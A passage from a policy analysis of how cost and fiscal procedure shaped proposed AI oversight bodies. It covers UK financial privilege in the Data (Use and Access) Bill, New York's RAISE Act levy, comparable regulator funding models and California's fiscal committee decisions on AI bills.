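Neither version of the bill got that far. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* shows that the first version had its second reading in the Lords on March 22, 2024, skipped the committee stage and reached third reading on May 10. A general election ended the session two weeks later. In his third reading speech, recorded in *Motion*, Holmes thanked the Labour and Liberal Democrat leadership in the Lords for supporting all the bill's principles. Labour won the election but did not take up his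 bill.

Holmes reintroduced the bill on March 4, 2025. As of July 2026, Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* listed nothing after that day's first reading, which is a formality. Cost is therefore a poor explanation for the failure of either version, and a lack of government interest is a better one. Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords* reported that the government had just put AI regulation "very firmly on the back burner", and ministers already had a testing body, the AI Security Institute, set up without a statute.

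### How financial privilege works

The Commons has claimed control over taxes and spending since the 17th century. *Financial Privilege*, a House of Commons note that two senior officials wrote in about 2012, explains how the claim applies to Lords amendments. The Clerk of Legislation, a politically neutral official, decides which amendments have a financial effect, and the government has no say in that decision.

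MPs can still accept an amendment that "engages" financial privilege, and they accepted 223 of 266 such amendments (84 percent) in the three years the note covers. When they reject one, privilege is the only reason they give to the Lords, whatever they argued in the debate. The officials explain that adding another reason would suggest that the Commons hadn't noticed the cost or didn't care about its financial powers.

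When the Commons rejects a Lords amendment on grounds of financial privilege, the Lords do not insist on it but may propose a different one in its place, according to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*.

Very small costs can trigger the rule. Lord Lisvane, who had made these decisions as Clerk of Legislation, told the Lords that privilege works on "something of a hair trigger" (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Lisvane*, 2016). He had once applied it to an amendment that only required a consultation before a land tax took effect, because the consultation might delay the revenue. The threshold for California's Senate committee is a cost to the General Fund of $50,000 in a year.

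In many cases, Lords amendments would have a real effect on public finances. In March 2026 MPs rejected 12 Lords amendments to a bill on pension contributions and National Insurance, a payroll tax. Parallel Parliament's *National Insurance Contributions (Employer Pensions Contributions) Bill* (2026) records the Commons' reason, which was that a change would "alter the financial arrangements" MPs had made.

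### Three amendments on AI training data

The government introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill in the Lords to make data easier to share and use, and left copyright out of it. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, wanted the bill to require AI companies to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data, so that writers, musicians and publishers could enforce their rights or sell licenses. Ministers had just consulted the public on AI and copyright and were still reviewing 11,500 responses.

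MPs removed an early version of the duty in May 2025. The Lords then sent back three more versions, each requiring less of the government than the one before.

| Lords amendment | What ministers would have to do | Enforcement | Official reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49B | Propose disclosure rules within 12 months of the Act | Required | Charges on public funds |
| 49D | Propose disclosure rules within six months of a government report on AI and copyright | Optional | Charges on public funds |
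| 49F | Make a statement and publish a draft bill within three months of the report | None yet | Unnecessary, and wrong to require a draft bill so soon |

The DPO Centre, a data protection consultancy, reports that peers passed amendment 49B by 272–125 on May 12. Two days later, the deputy speaker told MPs that the amendment engaged financial privilege. In that debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Consideration of Lords message* (2025), the data minister, Chris Bryant, argued that this was the wrong bill for copyright and that the government should deal with transparency, licensing and technical standards together. He also said that disclosure rules were pointless without enforcement, and that enforcement would normally need a full bill of its own. The Commons rejected 49B by 297–168, according to Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025).

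The following day Baroness Twycross, a minister, defended the use of privilege in the Lords. She said that the country had "fought a civil war over taxes and the primacy of the Commons", and that it was not for peers to criticize MPs for using the rule (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Kidron then accused the government of using "procedure rather than policy". Twycross answered that the disclosure duty did not belong in the bill.

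Kidron tried to remove the cost by making enforcement optional. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* shows that regulations "must" provide for enforcement under 49B but "may" do so under 49D. According to Westminster Brief, she told the Lords that the new version therefore involved no financial commitment for enforcement. Baroness Jones, the minister in charge of the bill in the Lords, had already argued when opening the debate that "must" or "may" made no difference, because the government would still have to work out who would enforce the rules and how. Peers passed 49D by 289–118, a bigger majority than before.

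MPs rejected 49D on May 22 by 195–124, giving the same reason as for 49B. So 49F asked only for a ministerial statement and a draft bill. MPs rejected it on June 3 by 317–185. The summary on MP Valerie Vaz's website (Vaz, 2025) gives charges on public funds as the reason for this vote too, but the official reason doesn't mention money.

The Lords could insist on 49F because MPs had not used privilege against it, and they did so on June 4 by 221 votes to 116. If neither House had given way, the whole bill would have failed. Before the vote, Kidron promised to accept whatever the Commons did next. She said in her speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), that the disagreement had lasted so long largely because the Commons had twice invoked privilege "with a very low bar".

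The government again refused the draft bill and offered reports instead. Ministers would publish an economic impact assessment and a report on AI and copyright within nine months, and a progress statement at six months if these weren't ready by then. Peers accepted this on June 11, and the bill became law on June 19 without a disclosure duty.

### Whether the cost was material

The official reasons for rejecting 49B and 49D include no cost figure, but enforcing the amendments would have cost money. In California, the Department of Justice asked for eight positions and about $2 million a year to enforce SB 53. A British regulator enforcing 49B might have needed more, because the amendment covered any business offering an AI model to a significant number of British users. Ten times California's figure would have been about $20 million a year. The government could have paid that if it wanted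 the policy, or charged companies for it, as the communications regulator Ofcom does.

The cost of 49D is much harder to find. Civil servants would have had to draft regulations, but ministers could have left out enforcement. Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative MP, complained that a rule containing only "may" required no spending and using privilege against it set a worrying precedent. The deputy speaker told him the decision belonged to the Chair, not the government.

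Her answer shows that ministers didn't invent the financial objection, but it doesn't explain why they opposed the amendment. In the same debate, Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that 49D covered only part of the problem and would leave too much to whoever held his job. He didn't argue that it was too expensive. He also objected that it contained no enforcement powers. This was not quite right, since the text allowed ministers to add them. Kidron had made enforcement optional to avoid the financial objection.

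What happened to 49F is the best evidence that cost was secondary. According to Westminster Brief, the Chair told MPs on June 10 that nothing in the Lords' latest message engaged financial privilege, yet the government still asked them to reject the draft bill. Jones had told the Lords on June 4 that ministers would not prejudge the consultation, an objection that applied equally to all three amendments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025).

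Money did have some relevance, though. In Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), Jones said enforcement had triggered privilege, and promised that the government's report would cover how to enforce the rules and who should do it. Ministers had a fair point that a disclosure duty needs an enforcer, which in turn needs funding.

On the last day, Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer and independent peer, proposed an amendment that would have required AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they used, unless they had a license from the owner. Copyright owners would have enforced this duty through private lawsuits. He told peers, in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, that he had designed the amendment to respect the Commons' control of money. It would have required no new regulator, but a novelist would have had to pay lawyers to sue a large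 AI company. Bryant had pointed out in May that Getty Images could afford to defend its rights in court but most artists couldn't.

Financial privilege affected the outcome even if cost didn't motivate the government. Twice it stopped the Lords from insisting on an enforceable or partly enforceable duty, and Kidron had to write a new amendment each time. By the time peers could insist, the amendment they were defending only requested a draft bill.

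### The Commission prices its own proposal

In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, and financial rules require it to attach a statement of the expected cost and number of staff to any proposal that affects the EU budget. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can then change the proposal. A new body doesn't depend on a separate motion that a hostile executive can refuse to move, because the Commission, which is the EU's executive, proposed the body itself.

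When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it forecast that each member state would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to supervise the law, depending on which regulators the country already had. Across 27 countries, that is 27 to 675 people. National governments would pay them, so their salaries would not come from the EU budget.

For its own work, the Commission planned only a small team to support a board of national regulators and run a database of high-risk AI systems. The 2021 proposal did not give it the job of supervising the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Legislators added rules for these models during the negotiations and made the Commission responsible for enforcing them, so the original forecast left out some of the most technical work in the final law. California's legislators likewise gave incident reporting to the Office of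 Emergency Services after the fiscal committees had finished with SB 53.

The Commission found the staff inside its own organization. It set up the AI Office within its technology department in January 2024 and announced that May that the office would employ more than 140 people. By 2025 it had more than 125. That is a large staff compared with the 2021 plan, and probably more than the American testing center could afford on $10 million a year. But some of these people work on research, robotics and industrial policy instead of checking whether model developers comply with the law. Because the office is part of the Commission, the Commission can also move its posts to other work.

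National authorities have weaker guarantees. The AI Act requires governments to give them adequate money, staff and technical resources, and to report on those resources every two years, but it sets no minimum. Many governments missed the August 2, 2025 deadline to name their authorities. The delays show that a forecast made in Brussels did not ensure that national governments were ready on time, but they don't prove a shortage of money, because some governments may have been arguing over which regulator should get the job.

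Early costing helped the AI Act through its first stage because legislators could see that the estimated cost was modest and that the Commission was willing to pay its share. It helped less afterward, because the Commission had to find staff for duties it hadn't included in its estimate, and each national authority still depends on its own government for funding.

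## Paying for a regulator by levy or guaranteed money

The EU's national authorities depend on their governments' budgets, but New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act makes the largest AI developers pay for the state office that supervises them through a levy, a compulsory charge on regulated firms. A levy spares taxpayers most of the cost, but someone still has to decide how much the regulator may spend, and someone can usually cut that amount. Four older regulators with levies or guaranteed money show how much protection such funding gives. In 2025 Republicans in Congress cut the maximum budget of one by almost half and tried to abolish another.

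### The office in New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025, according to its Senate sponsor's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025). By then she had agreed with legislators to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", which is not an objection to what it would cost the state. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

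MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that, under the amendments, developers will send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers, instead of to the Attorney General. The office can also write regulations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

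The final text, published by the New York State Senate, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours, and the office must review their reports. Large developers (over $500 million in yearly revenue) must also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. From 2028 the office will publish an annual report and recommend changes to the law. The Attorney General can sue large developers for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

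Each large developer must file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and pay its share of the office's costs. A large developer that fails to file or pay may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The office can also fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file, and charge it an additional amount equal to what it owes if it pays late. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but pay none of the office's costs.

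The levy covers "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the law. The act neither caps nor estimates the total. New York has no counterpart to CBO, and a bill's sponsor usually describes its fiscal effects in a memorandum. Legislators therefore approved an office without an independent estimate of its cost, although the companies that would pay for it could easily afford it.

### What "pro rata" leaves open

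The act also doesn't specify how to divide the cost among large developers. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a copy of the section from the state's code, says only that DFS will charge them "in pro rata shares", without specifying what the shares are proportional to.

The choice could matter a great deal to a smaller company. Suppose the office costs $3 million a year, enough for 12 positions at $250,000 each, and three developers with yearly revenues of $300 billion, $30 billion and $1 billion have to pay for it.

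| Developer's revenue | Equal shares | Shares in proportion to revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $1 million | $2.72 million |
| $30 billion | $1 million | $272,000 |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $9,000 |

Equal shares would cost the smallest company 0.1 percent of its revenue, which is affordable but over 100 times what it would pay if shares were based on revenue. But under the revenue method, a company that earns most of its money from advertising or online shopping could pay for nearly the whole office, even if its AI models create little work for the office. DFS could also divide the cost according to how many frontier models each company has or how much computing power it used to train them.

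The laws on DFS's other levies are more specific. Under the New York State Senate's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* (2022), insurers pay in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state. For banks and virtual currency firms, DFS's superintendent may choose any "just and reasonable" proportions. Public.Law's *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 2914* (2022) uses the same phrase for pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug plans for insurers. The RAISE Act doesn't include that phrase, but the office can probably set the formula by regulation.

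DFS also has a way to collect money before spending it. Banks, insurers and virtual currency firms normally pay a quarter of their estimated yearly bill on March 10, three weeks before the state's fiscal year begins, and the rest in three later installments. DFS corrects the total once it knows its actual costs. The RAISE Act has no payment schedule, so the office will need to adopt one.

### The bill for the months before the levy

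The state had to start building the office before the law took effect. In testimony for the *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, Asrow (2026), then the acting head of DFS, described Hochul's plan for an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DFS would support DIGIT, but it would be a "stand-alone office" responsible for digital safety in general. DIGIT later took on the RAISE Act. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Developers could start registering on November 10.

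DFS cannot charge developers until January 1, so DIGIT's first salaries had to come from another source. DFS may be able to recover those salaries from developers later because they were costs of preparing to administer the act. It could not recover the cost of DIGIT's unrelated work on digital safety from developers, so that work will need other funding for as long as it continues.

The levy probably doesn't pay for enforcement in court either. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit on November 17 to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and that she was still hiring. The act lets DFS charge for the cost of administering developers' obligations, but it doesn't provide for passing any of that money to the Attorney General.

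The money DFS collects isn't automatically available to DIGIT. New York's constitution forbids payments from the state treasury without an appropriation. Under the 2026–27 budget bill, published by the New York State Senate, no agency can use money the bill appropriates until the state's budget director issues a certificate of approval. Justia's *Expenses Of Department; Assessments* (2006), an older banking law, shows the usual sequence, in which the treasury paid the regulator's expenses and levies on banks then reimbursed the treasury. A governor or legislature that wanted a weaker AI office could therefore give it less to spend, and developers would then pay less.

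### How CBO scores a levy

Under federal budget rules, money the government compels people to pay, such as a tax or a fine, normally counts as revenue. Money from something more like a sale, such as a national park entrance fee, counts as an offset to spending. A charge on regulated companies is compulsory and would usually be revenue, but Congress can write a law that treats it as an offset, as it has for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The SEC sets a fee on securities transactions to match its yearly appropriation, and can't spend more than that appropriation even if heavy trading brings in extra money.

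Labeling a charge as revenue rather than an offsetting fee changes the cost estimate because of a convention that CBO shares with Congress's tax estimators. When a company pays a new charge, it has less left for profits and wages, so the government collects less income and payroll tax. For charges that count as revenue, the estimators have typically subtracted about a quarter of the amount collected to account for this loss. They don't normally do this for offsetting fees.

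Take an imaginary federal AI office that costs $20 million a year and charges developers exactly $20 million. Congress could set up the levy in three ways, with these yearly effects in millions of dollars:

| Design | Net revenue | Spending without a yearly vote | Yearly appropriation, after fees | Change in the deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy is revenue, and the office spends it automatically | 15 | 20 | 0 | 5 higher |
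| Levy is revenue, and the office needs an appropriation | 15 | 0 | 20 | 15 lower until Congress provides the money, then 5 higher |
| Levy offsets a yearly appropriation | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Under the first design, developers pay for the whole office, yet the bill adds about $50 million to the deficit over ten years. The bill also creates mandatory spending, so it faces stricter budget rules. The second design looks best in CBO's estimate, which would show $150 million in deficit reduction over ten years and list the office's spending separately, as dependent on later laws. Congress could then collect the levy and spend nothing on the office. The third design appears to cost nothing and is the easiest to pass, but the office needs an appropriation every year, and developers owe nothing in any year it doesn't get one.

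California's Senate Appropriations Committee would give none of these designs credit for the fees, as with SB 1047's Frontier Model Division.

### Four regulators with protected money

| Regulator | Who sets the sum | Who can cut it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | The board proposes a budget and the SEC approves it | SEC, every year; Congress, by law | Survived an attempt to abolish it in 2025; smaller budget for 2026 |
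| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Its director, up to a legal maximum | Congress, by lowering the maximum; the director, by asking for less | Maximum cut by almost half in 2025 |
| Ofcom, for online safety | Ofcom, within a spending limit agreed with the government | The government, through that limit; Parliament, by law | Began charging fees for 2026–27 |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | Voters set a minimum; legislators can add to it | Voters | Minimum still in place |

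#### The auditors' regulator

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Most of its money comes from the audited companies rather than the auditors, and some comes from investment brokers. Each company pays in proportion to its market value, and the smallest pay nothing. The board needs no yearly appropriation, and because it has thousands of payers, no single company provides enough of the money to threaten it by withholding payment.

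In 2025 the House put a provision in President Trump's tax and spending bill to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. CBO expected this to reduce deficits by $771 million over ten years, even though the PCAOB is funded by a levy on companies and takes nothing from taxpayers. Most of the reduction comes from a scoring convention. The PCAOB's budget was about $400 million a year. Without the levy, companies would have had more taxable income, and the convention counts a quarter of the $400 million, or $100 million a year, as added tax revenue. Eight years of that comes to $800 million, close to CBO's figure. The SEC would still have needed people to inspect auditors, but their salaries would have come from later appropriations, which CBO counts separately.

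The provision was struck under the Byrd rule. The PCAOB's opponents then had an easier way to weaken it, because the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. The PCAOB's chair left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman. For 2026, the SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, with large cuts to board members' pay. The levy had protected the board from the yearly fight over appropriations but not from the SEC.

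#### The Bureau that draws on the central bank

Congress set up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 to protect people who borrow money or use banks. To keep the Bureau's budget out of the banking lobby's reach, Congress let the director ask the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for whatever the Bureau reasonably needed, up to a cap. The cap was 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising labor costs. By 2025 it was $823 million. Like a levy, this arrangement avoids a yearly vote, but banks don't pay for it.

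Senate Republicans first tried to lower the maximum to zero, which CBO expected to save about $6.4 billion over ten years. The Senate parliamentarian advised that this broke the Byrd rule. Congress then set the maximum at 6.5 percent, or about $446 million at 2025 prices. The Bureau had not been spending its full allowance, so the actual saving is smaller than the $377 million drop in the maximum. Based on CBO's estimate for a complete cutoff, the final version saves around $2 billion over the decade.

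The Bureau's guaranteed money made this cut easier because it was mandatory spending, which Congress could reduce through reconciliation without the 60 Senate votes that an ordinary spending bill needs. Opponents of an agency with a yearly appropriation usually can't use reconciliation, but they can cut off its money by blocking the appropriation. Guaranteed money therefore still made the Bureau harder to close through inaction.

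The law is also weak because the Federal Reserve sends money only when the Bureau's director asks for it. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the Bureau needed nothing for the next quarter because it already held more than $700 million. The administration later argued that the Federal Reserve had been losing money and so had no earnings for the Bureau to draw on. A federal judge rejected that argument in December, and Vought asked for $145 million the following month.

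#### Ofcom's fees on online services

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 made Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for protecting people from illegal and harmful material online. Companies with at least £250 million in worldwide revenue from regulated services must pay for this work, unless they earn less than £10 million of it in the UK. Each pays the same percentage of that worldwide revenue, which Ofcom suggested in 2024 would be about 0.02 to 0.03 percent. A company with £10 billion of such revenue would therefore pay £2 million to £3 million a year.

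New York's law lacks this formula. The formula counts only revenue from the services Ofcom regulates, so a company doesn't pay more because it also sells groceries. Ofcom also solved the start-up problem by hiring staff years before the first fees were due, using money from radio spectrum licenses that it would otherwise have passed to the Treasury. It can recover that money from online services later.

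Ofcom can't raise the fee rate freely because its total spending must stay within a limit agreed with the government. Fees have protected its online safety work from competing directly with hospitals and schools for funding, but ministers still influence the size of that work.

#### A minimum set by voters

Californians created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020 by approving Proposition 24. The measure gives the agency $10 million a year from the General Fund, adjusted for inflation, which is enough for about 40 positions at $250,000 each. Legislators may provide more, but they can amend the measure themselves only in ways that further its purpose, so they would probably need another popular vote to reduce the funding below that minimum.

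The agency has kept its guaranteed money while the state has cut or delayed other programs. But the money comes from taxpayers, and legislators can't move it to something more urgent in a bad budget year. The guarantee also hasn't kept politics out of the agency's work. In 2025 Newsom and business groups objected to its draft rules on automated decisions, and its board narrowed them.

The agency has relied on fees to fund new duties. It registers data brokers, companies that sell personal information about people they have no direct dealings with, and it had to build a system that lets Californians tell all of them to delete their data. To pay for the system, it raised the yearly registration fee from $400 to $6,600 in 2025. With about 500 brokers, that would raise $3.3 million. The fee rose so much because only a few hundred companies share a fixed cost.

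### Whether legislators lose control

Legislators who vote on an agency's budget every year can ask what it did with last year's money and refuse further funding if they dislike the answer. Opponents of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau argued that its funding removed this check so completely that it was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 in 2024, holding that an appropriation only has to be a law that identifies a source of public money and what an agency may use it for. The dissenters thought this would let Congress give away its most important power over the executive.

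Congress cut the Bureau's maximum without much trouble in 2025, which weakens that fear. New York's legislators have kept even more control, because DIGIT needs an appropriation to spend its levy. They have, however, given up a reason to look closely at the amount. A committee that has to find $3 million in the General Fund will ask whether $2 million would be enough, but it may not ask if OpenAI and Google are paying.

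A levy can also make it easier for a regulator to grow. Asrow told legislators that DFS had tripled its virtual currency team, which virtual currency firms pay for. The larger team may have been the right size for the job. *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a proposed second act that would give New York's regulators more power over how companies develop models and require audits by state-licensed auditors. If its sponsors kept the present levy, the extra staff would cost the General Fund little, but developers would have one more reason to lobby against the act.

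### Whether payers gain influence

The usual worry about capture is that a regulator will go easy on the companies that pay its salaries. The worst American example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal bank regulator funded by fees from the banks it supervised. Some lenders could choose their regulator, and in 2007 the mortgage company Countrywide switched to the office. Washington Mutual, which supplied 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue, failed in 2008 after years of reckless lending that the office had noticed but done little to stop. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

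That office had to compete for the institutions that funded it, but DIGIT does not. A developer can avoid New York's levy only by leaving the state, and few companies would give up such a large market to save a few hundred thousand dollars. Developers also have no say over the levy's total. An auditor that a developer hires and can replace next year has a much stronger reason to please the developer than DIGIT does.

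Companies can still gain influence over a regulator when their payments are compulsory. American drug companies pay fees that cover around two-thirds of the Food and Drug Administration's work on human drugs. The law authorizing those fees expires every five years, and before Congress votes on renewing it, the agency negotiates the new terms with the industry, including how fast it should review applications. The RAISE Act's levy has no expiry date, so developers won't get a regular opportunity to negotiate terms.

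The separate unit under the Attorney General also provides some protection, because DIGIT can't stop her from suing. But developers send their incident reports to DIGIT, which only has to consider passing them on. If DIGIT became too friendly with the companies, she might never see the reports she needed.

### Whether too few companies pay

The PCAOB can lose 50 payers in a year with little effect, but New York's list of large frontier developers will probably include only about ten companies. If ten companies split a $3 million bill equally, each would pay $300,000. If mergers and departures left six, each would pay $500,000 toward the same bill. Each company would also have enough at stake to hire a lawyer to challenge the formula, and a successful challenge by one would raise the others' shares.

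Small developers can add to the cost too, since DIGIT has to review the incident reports they send. It can also choose to review reports from the public. There is a case for charging only the largest companies for this, though it could seem unfair. Their models are the most likely to need close supervision, and the amounts are small for them: $500,000 is at most 0.1 percent of the revenue of any company that has to pay.

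The sums would become harder to defend if the office began testing models itself. The most that any published proposal would authorize for the federal testing center is $100 million a year. If the office cost that much and ten companies split the bill equally, each would pay $10 million. That would be 2 percent of revenue for a company just above New York's threshold, but 0.003 percent for one with $300 billion in revenue. A formula based on revenue would fix most of that unfairness, but one or two companies would then pay for almost the entire regulator.

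## How much does cost explain?

A levy like New York's removes most of the cost to taxpayers, but it can save an AI oversight body only if that cost would otherwise have stopped it. The table lists seven bodies that lawmakers dropped, delayed, closed, or left without money or a statute.

| Body | Official estimate | Where it was cut or stalled | Reason given | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
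| Frontier Model Division (California, 2024) | Unclear | Assembly fiscal committee | Industry concerns, simpler structure | Other agencies took its duties, until the veto |
| Register of AI auditors (California, 2025) | $5–10 million a year | Senate fiscal committee | None | Became law in 2026, to open by 2029 |
| AI Standards and Safety Commission (California, 2026) | Likely tens of millions a year | Author's amendments, after both fiscal committees | None | GovOps designates assessors |
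| CalCompute consortium (California, 2026) | $2.5 million in total | State budget | Unclear | A volunteer group's report |
| Statute for the federal testing center (2024) | Not estimated | No floor vote | None | The center, on yearly funding |
| AI Authority (Britain, from 2023) | None | House of Lords | Ministers had put off AI regulation | A testing institute without a statute |
| Office of Technology Assessment (US, 1995) | $22 million a year | Appropriations bill | Savings, duplication | Its statute, and later a team at GAO |

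Saving money was a stated reason only in the case of the Office of Technology Assessment, whose budget was about 1 percent of the spending in the bill that closed it.

Two smaller cases also point to policy disputes. New Hampshire senators dropped a proposed AI oversight position in the state's Department of Justice. Citizens Count's *SB 657* (2026) shows that they also dropped a right to sue over deceptive uses of AI, which would have needed no new officials. A Hawaii bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Safety and Regulation would have banned AI products until someone proved to the office that they were safe. Civil Beat's *SB 2923* (2026) lists the bill as failed, with a January referral to committees as its last action. A ban that broad could have defeated the bill even if the office had cost nothing.

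### What each explanation predicts

If cost determines which proposed bodies are created, expensive ones should fail more often than cheap ones, and a proposal should survive once its sponsor finds a cheaper way to run the body. But legislative leaders may also use fiscal committees to settle policy quietly. In that case, a bill's chances should depend partly on its author's party and allies, and some bills with almost unanimous support should fail without explanation.

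It's also possible that companies or the governor would have stopped these bodies regardless of cost. If so, we would expect a body to fail wherever opponents had a chance to block it, even after the fiscal committees had approved it, and the bill to lose other provisions opponents disliked at the same time.

These explanations overlap because departments that answer to the governor supply many of the estimates. A governor who doesn't want a proposed commission can stay silent if a department warns that the commission will cost tens of millions of dollars.

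### Which bills the fiscal committees hold

California's two fiscal committees considered 854 bills on August 13, 2026, and held about a quarter of them, according to the California State Association of Counties' *Legislative Update* (2026). The two committees held bills at almost the same rate, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's published results and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026). The rates differed much more by the party of the bills' authors.

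| Committee | All bills held | Republican authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 80 of 293 (27%) | 23 of 37 (62%) | 57 of 256 (22%) |
| Senate | 148 of 561 (26%) | 28 of 64 (44%) | 120 of 497 (24%) |
| Both | 228 of 854 (27%) | 51 of 101 (50%) | 177 of 753 (24%) |

Democrats control both houses, and the committees held Republican bills about twice as often as the rest. Republicans may have proposed costlier bills, but those held included bills on highway project notices, the opening of mountain passes and a report on 911. These don't sound like the most expensive bills on the list. The Senate committee also released a pension bill, AB 1383, that CSAC says would raise costs by several billion dollars over twenty years.

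The opening remarks at the Assembly hearing gave two general reasons for holding a bill, which are that it duplicates current law or that its money would do more good elsewhere (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations*, 2026). Both are partly judgments about policy. At a Senate suspense hearing in May, also transcribed by CalMatters, the presiding senator told the audience to treat any bill not called aloud as held. The committee promised to post a revised cost estimate for each bill it amended that day, but made no such promise for the bills it held.

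### The AI bills held in August 2026

The Assembly committee's list includes 13 measures on AI, chatbots, automated decisions, digital imitations of people, or jobs lost to technology. The committee held four of them, or 31 percent, compared with 27 percent of all its bills. If it had released one more, the share of AI bills held would have been below average. The sample is too small to prove that the committee treated AI bills like any others, but there is no sign that it singled them out.

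The four measures were SB 833 on critical infrastructure, SB 1106 on AI agents, SB 1146 on health-related digital replicas, and SCR 82, which proposed a work group on the use of AI. The Senate committee held at least two more. AB 412 would have made developers of generative AI document the copyrighted works they trained on, and AB 2545 would have created an advisory panel to study AI's effects on workers.

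Official estimates don't separate the bills that passed from those that failed:

| Bill | Estimated cost to the state | Result on August 13 |
|---|---|---|
| AB 412 | Marked as having no fiscal effect in June | Held |
| SB 833 | $1.5 million a year for training and tracking, perhaps tens of millions for all agencies | Held |
| AB 1405 | $5–10 million a year (2025 estimate) | Passed |
| SB 813 | Likely tens of millions a year | Passed |

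If cost decided the outcome, AB 412 should have been the safest of the four bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) labels the June 11 version "Fiscal: No", which normally means a bill skips the fiscal committee. According to CalMatters' *AB 412* (2026), the latest version is dated June 30, and the fiscal committee held it six weeks later. The new version may have added work for a state agency, but most of the bill's duties fell on AI developers.

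SB 833 fits the cost explanation better. It would have required state agencies to have a person monitor AI systems that help run critical infrastructure and approve the systems' proposed actions. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 833 (McNerney)* (2025) estimated that the Department of Technology would need three positions, with $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year afterward. Other agencies' costs might have reached tens of millions of dollars a year.

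But SB 833 had been stuck since 2025, and Senator Jerry McNerney had already introduced another bill, SB 1011, about AI in the power grid (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). In August 2026 the committee may simply have dropped a bill that its author no longer needed.

SB 1106 and SB 947 are a more puzzling pair, because the Assembly committee held the bill with more Senate support. The Senate had passed SB 1106, on AI agents, 39–0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)*, 2026). It had passed SB 947, which limits how employers use automated decision systems, 29–9 (Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, *SB 947 (McNerney)*, 2026), and the Assembly committee released that bill. Senators may have found SB 1106 easy to support because they expected the Assembly to stop it, which would fit the idea of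 leaders settling policy quietly. Or SB 1106 may simply have been the more expensive bill.

### A commission priced at tens of millions of dollars

SB 813's commission is the hardest case to explain, because it had the highest known estimate of the California bodies in the first table and still got through the fiscal committee. According to the Assembly committee's August 5 analysis, posted by CalMatters, the annual cost to the General Fund was unknown but "likely totaling tens of millions of dollars". The money would have paid for an online portal, office space, AI experts to turn working groups' advice into standards, and staff to run meetings and take the standards through the state's rulemaking process.

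The analysis does not include a staff count. At $250,000 a position, $20 million would pay for 80 people, which seems a lot for a commission that wrote voluntary standards. Congress allowed the federal testing center at most $10 million in 2026, half that amount. The estimate may well have been too high, but it was the one the committee had when it voted 11–3 to pass the bill with the commission still in it.

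The committee then sent the bill to the Rules Committee, which it did with no other bill that day, according to its list of results. Eleven days later, McNerney's amendments removed the commission there. The unusual route suggests that by August 13 legislative leaders already expected a rewrite. If so, they were settling the policy quietly, but they made the change outside the fiscal committee.

The Department of Technology, part of Newsom's administration, had also objected. It had no duties under SB 813, but it told the committee that the commission would overlap with its own work under SB 53 and might produce competing recommendations. The department belongs to GovOps, and the August 24 amendments gave GovOps the commission's work. The objection shows that the department had a reason to want a change, but it doesn't prove that the administration demanded this one.

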